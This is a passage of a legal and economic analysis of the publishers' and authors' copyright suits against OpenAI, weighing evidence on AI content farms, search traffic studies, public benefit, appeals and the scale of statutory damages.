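The publishers' brief gives Prism News as an example, describing 200 AI-generated publications with four employees. Interlochen Public Radio's *Michigan’s newest newsrooms are AI machines built on others’ reporting* (2026) reports that Prism's site for Grand Traverse County, Michigan, published two to six local stories a day under the names of nearly 40 journalists who didn't exist. The site did no reporting of its own. A young chicken farmer found a story about himself that summarized one by a local outlet, UpNorthLive, though nobody from Prism had contacted him. The company planned to make its money from advertising.

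Prism announced its launch in May 2026 and had closed by 17 August, more than two weeks before the publishers filed their brief. *Prism News shuts down network of more than 200 AI-generated local news* (Howard, 2026) quotes its farewell message, which says that the company had completed its "initial experiment". Prism had published thousands of articles. At the publishers' price, 10,000 articles would have cost $68, so it probably didn't close because of the cost of writing.

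The only audience figure comes from a press release in which Prism claimed "hundreds of thousands of visitors". Even if that meant 900,000, each publication would have averaged fewer than 4,500, and many served hobbyists such as bonsai growers and drone racers. Prism shows that a handful of people can start a large network of news sites very cheaply, but it is poor evidence that such a network takes many readers from other publishers.

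Prism isn't a clear example of dilution either, because its chicken story depended on UpNorthLive's story, much as a chatbot's answer depends on the article it fetches. If a rewrite stays too close to the original, the original publisher can sue over the copying itself. Another network, Nota News, closed after questions about copied content on its site for Henrico, Virginia, grew into a wider plagiarism scandal, according to Axios' *AI local news network shuts down after plagiarism found* (2026). A better example would be a site whose model wrote its own reports from public records, such as council minutes, and drew readers away from the local paper.

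### Counting sites and counting readers

NewsGuard (2026), a company that rates the reliability of news sites, had identified 3,006 "AI content farms" by March 2026, more than double the number a year earlier. It was finding another 300 to 500 sites a month.

The growth is probably real, but NewsGuard had just started using Pangram's automated detector to find the sites, and better detection would raise the count even if the number of sites hadn't changed. NewsGuard also sells the list to advertisers, who have more reason to buy it if the problem is large. NewsGuard's definition is fairly narrow. A site must contain a substantial amount of AI text, fail to disclose this clearly, and look to an ordinary reader like the work of human journalists. The publishers' own example, Prism, might not have qualified, because it had a page disclosing its use of AI.

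Sites of this kind existed before ChatGPT. "Pink slime" networks, which imitate local papers, have existed since before 2016, and one of them, Metric Media, ran an estimated 1,200 sites. Older networks used simple algorithms or cheap labour to rewrite stories. Some of today's sites would presumably exist without language models, but there would be fewer of them and they would publish less. Some aren't commercial. NewsGuard links 358 of the 3,006 sites it has identified to a pro-Russian influence operation, which doesn't need advertising to keep going.

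Evidence about readers is much thinner. NewsGuard says 141 major brands had advertised on content farms within two months, but the count doesn't show how much they spent. The largest audience figure comes from DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026), about a network of channels covering the war in Ukraine. The figure shows that people will watch synthetic news, but they watched it on YouTube and may not have been choosing it over a newspaper.

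People in local journalism disagree about the effect. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism school, told Interlochen Public Radio that such sites take clicks and advertising money from real newsrooms, but he gave no figures. A newspaper editor on Martha's Vineyard told GBH News (2025) that a nearby pink slime site did not compete with his paper "for eyeballs", but he worried that readers would mistake it for real reporting. That would seriously harm journalism, but it is not the kind of lost sale factor four usually concerns.

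A newspaper could also lose money without losing readers. Advertisers often buy space automatically across thousands of sites, so a vast supply of cheap pages might lower the price every site gets. This would be dilution in nearly the literal sense, and it may be the publishers' most promising version of the claim, but no public study has measured this effect.

Established publishers also use AI to write. The Columbia Journalism Review reports that USA Today Co., the country's largest newspaper publisher, uses it to create content for several local sites near Boston. If competition from machine-written news counts under factor four, competition from those sites would seem to count too. However, Zhao and Berman (2025), in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, found no evidence that large publishers had sped up their output of text. The publishers had added more images and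 interactive features instead.

### Goldfarb's study of ChatGPT users

OpenAI's main evidence on traffic comes from Avi Goldfarb, an economist it retained. He used data on individuals to estimate how starting to use ChatGPT changed their visits to the plaintiffs' websites, and found no effect. This is better than looking at a site's total traffic, which also rises and falls with elections, wars and changes at Google. OpenAI says the publishers' experts have criticized the analysis without producing one of their own.

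Like Leonard's comparison of copied and uncopied books, Goldfarb's study would not detect dilution, because people in Orlando could leave the *Orlando Sentinel* for a machine-written local site whether or not they used ChatGPT. His result is relevant to the other claim, that ChatGPT's answers replace visits.

How much his study shows about that claim depends partly on the dates of his data, which OpenAI's summary omits. In an independent study, *The Impact of LLM Adoption on Online User Behavior*, Padilla, Lam and colleagues (2025) followed 2,041 households that started using language models in 2022 and 2023. The households' use of ordinary search engines eventually fell by more than 20 per cent, while their visits to news sites didn't change. But nearly all chatbots at the time worked from fixed training data and couldn't report current news, so they could hardly have replaced a newspaper.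 ChatGPT's search feature reached free users only in December 2024.

The effect may also depend on a website's size. Padilla and colleagues found that smaller websites lost a significant share of their visits, while the most visited ones lost none. Goldfarb had too little data to study individual visitors to The Intercept or the Center for Investigative Reporting, both small non-profit publishers. He used a cruder test, looking at their overall traffic, and again found no effect.

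### The publishers' accounts

OpenAI also points out that the plaintiffs are doing well. The Times passed its goal of 12 million subscribers in 2025 and is on course for 15 million by the end of 2027. Its digital advertising revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $114.0 million, up 20.7 per cent from a year earlier. Ziff Davis's revenue grew 3.5 per cent in 2025, and the company did not list generative AI as a material risk in its annual report. In August 2026, however, Ziff Davis wrote $54.8 million off the value of its health media business as advertising revenue fell.

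These figures show that AI has not ruined the Times. They are weak evidence on whether it has lost readers, because a company can grow and still be smaller than it would have been without AI. The Times also sells games and recipes, which a chatbot's summary of the news doesn't replace. The write-off at Ziff Davis is equally weak evidence of harm from AI, since advertising can fall for many reasons.

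Zhao and Berman's data on 30 newspaper sites suggest that newspapers have lost traffic overall. Before May 2024, direct visits had declined moderately while visits from search engines held steady. Both fell after Google introduced AI Overviews, the summaries it puts above its search results, and changed its ranking system that August. This timing suggests that Google is a more likely cause of the decline than OpenAI.

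They also found that publishers who blocked AI companies' crawlers had about 7 per cent fewer visits in the following weeks. If chatbots only took readers away, one would expect visits to rise. But chatbots sent publishers very little traffic at the time, so a 7 per cent drop seems surprisingly large. The estimate for human visitors alone is also imprecise.

### What Microsoft recorded about Copilot

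The publishers point to the burden of proof, but they also rely on Microsoft's own records. Microsoft compared how often people clicked through to Times, Daily News and Ziff Davis sites from its chatbot, Copilot, and from ordinary Bing results. The rate was lower for Copilot, but the size of the difference is redacted in the public version of the brief.

The comparison of click rates may be the publishers' best evidence, because it concerns their own websites and comes from a defendant. But a lower click rate doesn't necessarily mean lost visits, since people may ask Copilot to draft an email or explain a joke, which wouldn't have led them to a newspaper's site anyway. The comparison shows a loss only to the extent that people would otherwise have asked Bing the same questions.

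A public study of ChatGPT found a similar gap. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) examined the browsing records of American households from October 2024 to July 2025, while OpenAI was introducing ChatGPT's search feature. People went on to another website from 5.4 per cent of ChatGPT sessions and 31.1 per cent of Google queries. Sites that rely on advertising got a much smaller share of the visitors from ChatGPT than of those from Google.

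It is less clear whether those sessions replaced Google searches. Searches on Google, Bing and Yahoo eventually fell by about 39 per cent among households that took up ChatGPT, but the fall may have another cause, since households choose when to take it up, perhaps often because their needs have changed. For a cleaner test, Shi and colleagues used OpenAI's opening of the search feature to people without accounts on 5 February 2025. They found no detectable change in conventional searches overall, though households that had searched less beforehand cut back by about a third. *Beyond Search* (Gholami, Firullo and colleagues, 2026) found that people visited a greater number of different websites after taking up language models, but none of these results measures visits to the plaintiffs' sites.

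The publishers also cite the chief executive of Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites. He said that by June 2025 OpenAI was copying 1,500 pages for every visitor it sent back, compared with 18 for Google. The ratio shows how little traffic publishers get in return for their pages, but it doesn't show that they lost readers, because it would double if OpenAI copied twice as many pages, even if publishers kept every reader.

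### A randomized experiment with Google's summaries

The best causal evidence on AI answers comes from Agarwal and Sen's *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (2026). They recruited 1,065 Americans in January 2026 to use a browser extension for two weeks. For one randomly chosen group, the extension removed Google's AI Overviews and moved the other results up to fill the space, so nothing looked wrong. Another group saw Google as usual.

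On searches that triggered an AI Overview, people who saw it clicked on an average of 0.38 ordinary results per search, compared with 0.61 for people who didn't. The summaries therefore cut clicks by about 38 per cent. A later abstract by Agarwal (2026) gives 39.8 per cent. Both groups made about the same number of searches, so extra searches didn't make up for the lost clicks. Since an Overview appeared on about 42 per cent of searches, websites lost roughly one click for every ten searches overall.

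The effect on a particular site can be much smaller. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) compared English Wikipedia articles with the same articles in French and German, and estimated that AI Overviews reduced English Wikipedia's search traffic by about 5 per cent.

The experiment leaves little doubt that an AI answer can replace a visit to a website. This supports the claim about chatbots but not the one about dilution, because no participant was choosing between a newspaper and a machine-written imitation. The experiment also covers websites of every kind, not just news sites, and Google shows its summaries to people who are already searching, whereas someone who opens ChatGPT may not have intended to visit a website.

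### What the public can't see

Judge Stein has much of the missing evidence in front of him. OpenAI quotes the publishers' own expert on how traffic has changed at the Times, the Daily News papers and Ziff Davis since ChatGPT's release, but the public version blacks out the findings for all three. Readers of that version can't tell whether traffic rose or fell, though OpenAI clearly thinks the findings help its case. The Daily News papers' subscription figures are also missing, as are three full pages of the publishers' brief.

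If Microsoft's sealed records show that people who asked Copilot and Bing the same questions visited the Times half as often from Copilot as from Bing, the publishers would have direct evidence of lost visits, at least against Microsoft. The sealed material seems less likely to save the dilution claim, because the publishers would need to show that readers or advertisers left their sites for machine-written ones, and that OpenAI's models wrote what the machine-written sites published. Only OpenAI is likely to have good records on the second point, which may be why the publishers asked the court in 2025 to order OpenAI to produce documents about pink slime.

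## How much would dilution weigh, and what would follow from accepting it?

Judge Stein could accept the dilution theory and still find fair use. Judge Chhabria accepted it but ruled for Meta because the plaintiffs had no evidence of dilution. A judge could also find a real loss but consider it too small to defeat fair use, or decide that the benefits of training matter more. Rejecting the theory wouldn't guarantee OpenAI a win. Judge Alsup rejected it and still sent Anthropic to trial over its pirated books.

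Courts have no formula for weighing dilution in a fair use analysis, and the Second Circuit hasn't said how much market harm it takes to defeat a highly transformative use.

### What a transformative purpose does to factor four

A transformative purpose usually favours fair use under factor one. It also makes harm under factor four less likely, because the copy is less likely to replace the original.

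If dilution counts, the second advantage mostly disappears. The competition comes from new books, which a model can write however much OpenAI's purpose in training differed from the authors' purpose in writing. A judge who accepts dilution therefore can't infer from factor one that the market is unharmed. The transformative purpose would matter mainly in the final weighing of the factors.

Dilution could matter a great deal. The Department of Justice relies on a sentence in *Google Books* that makes a highly transformative use fair unless a competing substitute overcomes the value of its purpose. Judge Chhabria similarly demands that authors win factor four "decisively." The Copyright Alliance replies that a transformative purpose doesn't control the outcome. *Fox News v. TVEyes* supports that position, but the loss in that case came from clips of Fox's own programmes. The authors want the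 less certain loss from dilution to outweigh a purpose that both California judges thought highly transformative.

### Public benefit against the owner's loss

Two precedents let Stein weigh the public's gain against the authors' loss. In *Google v. Oracle*, the Supreme Court said factor four can include the public benefits that copying will probably produce. It told judges to ask whether those benefits relate to copyright's concern with new creative expression, and how important they are compared with the money the owner is likely to lose.

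The other is a Second Circuit case, *Bill Graham Archives v. Dorling Kindersley* (2006). A publisher had reproduced seven concert images at reduced size in an illustrated history of the Grateful Dead, after failing to agree on a fee with their owner. The court held that this was fair use. OpenAI (2026) quotes the court's test, which compares what the public gains if the use is allowed with what the owner gains if it is forbidden.

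OpenAI says more than a billion people use its models. In its news motion, it adds that The New York Times uses them too, through a tool called ChatExplorer. The Department of Justice argues that even if competitive harm counts, the benefits far outweigh it.

The size of the benefit depends on what would have happened without the unlicensed copying. If developers would have paid for books or trained on other text, the public would still have chatbots. The benefit of the copying would then be only the improvement it made, such as a better model or an earlier release. Chhabria applied this sort of comparison to the harm, and it seems fair to apply it to the benefit too. He also dismissed the idea that rulings for authors would stop the technology, reasoning that companies expecting such large profits would find a way to pay.

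Sag argues in his brief that licensing content at internet scale is impossible. If he is right, much more of ChatGPT's usefulness depends on unlicensed copying, and the public benefit of that copying is correspondingly larger. The Department takes no position on whether licensing is feasible, saying only that paying for licenses would at least slow American developers and put them at a disadvantage to foreign rivals. That harm is real but much smaller than losing language models altogether.

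Publishers object to this whole line of argument. In *AI's promise does not justify using any means to build it*, written for the publishers' trade body Digital Content Next, Kint (2026) argues that technological ambition is no defence for copying that harms creators. This overstates the law, because judges must consider public benefits under *Google v. Oracle*. But a benefit isn't always enough. The Internet Archive lost even though many people valued the free books it gave them.

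A judge worried about losing ChatGPT could also limit the remedy. The Supreme Court noted in *Campbell* that courts needn't automatically issue an injunction when a defendant goes beyond fair use. Stein could find infringement, leave the models running and make OpenAI pay. The public would then keep most of the models' benefit, so that benefit is a weaker reason to find fair use.

### When the same book is a benefit and a harm

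The Department of Justice cites an independent writer, a former physics teacher, who used a language model to help him challenge the Times's reporting on how much water data centres use. The Department counts this as a public benefit. But if people read him instead of the Times, the dilution theory would count that competition as harm.

OpenAI says copyright exists to promote progress by getting new works to the public, so more books serve that purpose. The book plaintiffs say that cheap new books will eventually leave the public with fewer human writers. Both could be right, because readers gain now and may lose later. Reimers and Waldfogel's estimate of what readers gained in 2025 supports OpenAI, but it can't measure what readers would lose if novelists stopped writing in 2030.

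If dilution counts as a harm, a judge has to compare what readers gain from a new AI-assisted romance with what other novelists lose. Otherwise, the judge weighs the romance only as a benefit.

*Google v. Oracle* complicates that comparison, because the benefits closest to copyright's concerns are new creative works, which are also the most likely to compete with the plaintiffs. Help with an email or a spreadsheet doesn't harm a novelist, but it has less to do with creative expression. OpenAI can reply that the Supreme Court took a broad view of creativity in that case, where the new works were largely phone apps.

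Opponents of dilution cite the Court's remark about the source of a loss to argue that sales lost to new books shouldn't count at all. A judge could use the remark more moderately, counting those sales but giving them less weight than sales lost to copies. The authors would then have to prove a very large loss to win on dilution alone.

### The other claims

The plaintiffs have several ways to win without dilution:

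- **Lost licensing fees.** OpenAI calls this claim circular, and it cites *Bill Graham*, where the owner couldn't claim fees for a transformative use.
- **Pirate libraries.** Stein could treat the downloads as a separate use that wasn't fair, as Alsup did with Anthropic's permanent library. OpenAI says that one lost sale per book is insignificant.
- **Outputs that reproduce text.** A copyright owner can sue over these even if training was fair, though they seem to be rare.

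The news publishers also claim that OpenAI illegally removed bylines and copyright notices from their articles. OpenAI argues that this claim fails if training was fair use, because the law forbids such removal only when it helps infringement.

### Judgment or trial

If Stein decides that dilution never counts, the parties' disagreement over AI-written books can't stop him from giving OpenAI judgment on training. If he decides that it can count, a trial is likely unless the evidence favours one side so clearly that no reasonable jury could disagree. A jury might then decide how many sales the authors lost, and Stein would decide, based on its findings, whether the use was fair.

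He could also split the case, for example by finding training fair use but sending the claims over pirated downloads to trial, or by reaching different results for novels and news. If the plaintiffs won on training, the amount of damages would still have to be decided. Any ruling before he certifies a class would bind only the named authors, though it would probably influence other courts.

Where a trial takes place could matter too. A judge who handles cases from several districts normally must send each one back to its original court for trial, unless the parties agree otherwise. Ziff Davis sued in Delaware, where the Third Circuit's decision in *Ross* binds trial judges.

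### Appeal to the Second Circuit

The losing side could appeal a final judgment to the Second Circuit, which would decide for itself whether factor four covers dilution. An order sending the case to trial isn't final, so the parties would normally have to wait until after judgment to appeal. Stein could certify an important and disputed legal question for an earlier appeal, but the Second Circuit would have to agree to hear it. *Ross* reached the Third Circuit this way.

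Stein's reasoning would affect what the appeals court has to decide. If he rejected dilution only as a matter of law and the Second Circuit disagreed, it would probably send the case back for him to examine the evidence. If he also found the evidence insufficient, the Second Circuit could uphold his decision without ruling on the theory. OpenAI has argued both points, so he could easily adopt both.

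The Second Circuit decided the appeals in *HathiTrust*, *Google Books* and the Internet Archive case between 17 and 23 months after the trial judge ruled. If Stein ruled in spring 2027, the court might not decide an appeal until late 2028 or 2029, and the losing side could then ask the Supreme Court to hear the case.

### What infringement could cost

The New York Times' *Third Amended Complaint* (2026) seeks "billions of dollars in statutory and actual damages". Rijo reports that OpenAI has accused the Times of pursuing "an undeserved payday".

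Statutory damages don't require proof of lost sales. Under section 504(c) of the Copyright Act, a copyright owner can choose them instead of actual losses and the infringer's profits. They normally range from $750 to $30,000 per work, with a maximum of $150,000 if the infringement was wilful and a minimum of $200 if the infringer had no reason to know it was infringing. The owner gets one award per work, however many models OpenAI trained on it. If OpenAI and Microsoft were jointly liable, a single award would cover both.

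The table applies the ordinary $750 minimum to the works in the suits. The count of Times issues is an estimate that assumes one newspaper a day from 1928 to 2024.

| Works counted | Number of awards | Total at $750 each |
|---|---|---|
| All asserted news works | 10.8 million | $8.1 billion |
| News works that the publishers' experts say OpenAI used in training | 6.3 million | $4.7 billion |
| All asserted news works, with the Times counted by issue | 4.8 million | $3.6 billion |
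| The Times alone, by article | 6,030,928 | $4.5 billion |
| The Times alone, by issue | about 35,400 | $27 million |
| The 212 books | 212 | $159,000 |

The publishers have asked Stein to rule that statutory damages are counted per article rather than per issue, according to PPC Land, and OpenAI disputes this. Counting per article would raise the Times's minimum by a factor of about 170. Section 504(c) treats all the parts of a compilation as one work, and a newspaper issue looks like a compilation of articles. But the Second Circuit has looked at how the owner released the works. In *Bryant v. Media Right Productions* (2010), it allowed one award per album to plaintiffs who had released their songs as albums. In *EMI v. MP3tunes* (2016), it upheld separate awards for songs that record companies had also sold individually.

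A Times article from 1950 first reached readers as part of that day's paper, while one from 2020 had its own web page. A court might therefore count old articles by issue and recent ones individually. That would reduce the total sharply, because two-thirds of the Times's asserted articles appeared before 1981.

The totals could also be far higher than the minimum. At the wilful maximum of $150,000 each, 10.8 million awards would come to $1.62 trillion, although an award anywhere near that would face a serious constitutional challenge as excessive. Even if the court counted by issue, the Times's 35,400 awards could total as much as $5.3 billion.

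In the book cases, the amount at stake depends mainly on whether Stein certifies a class. Anthropic settled *Bartz* for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book, according to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb's *The Open Questions in US Generative AI Copyright Litigation*. That implies about 500,000 books. A New York class of the same size would be entitled to at least $375 million if every book qualified.

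None of these sums measures the loss from dilution. The romance novelist in the earlier invented example lost $2,000 a year to unlicensed copying. If she had a dozen qualifying books, her minimum award would be $9,000, whether AI-written books had cost her that much or nothing. A court can still consider lost revenue when it sets an award within the statutory range.

The publishers would have to win on liability before collecting anything, and each work would have to qualify for statutory damages. Under section 412, a published work generally qualifies only if its owner registered the copyright before the infringement began or within three months of publication. If OpenAI copied a January 2020 article that June and the publisher first registered it in 2021, the publisher could seek only its actual losses and OpenAI's profits from the infringement. PayAuthors reports that OpenAI disputes the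 ownership and registration of millions of the articles, so the number of awards could be well below 6.3 million even if the publishers win on fair use.
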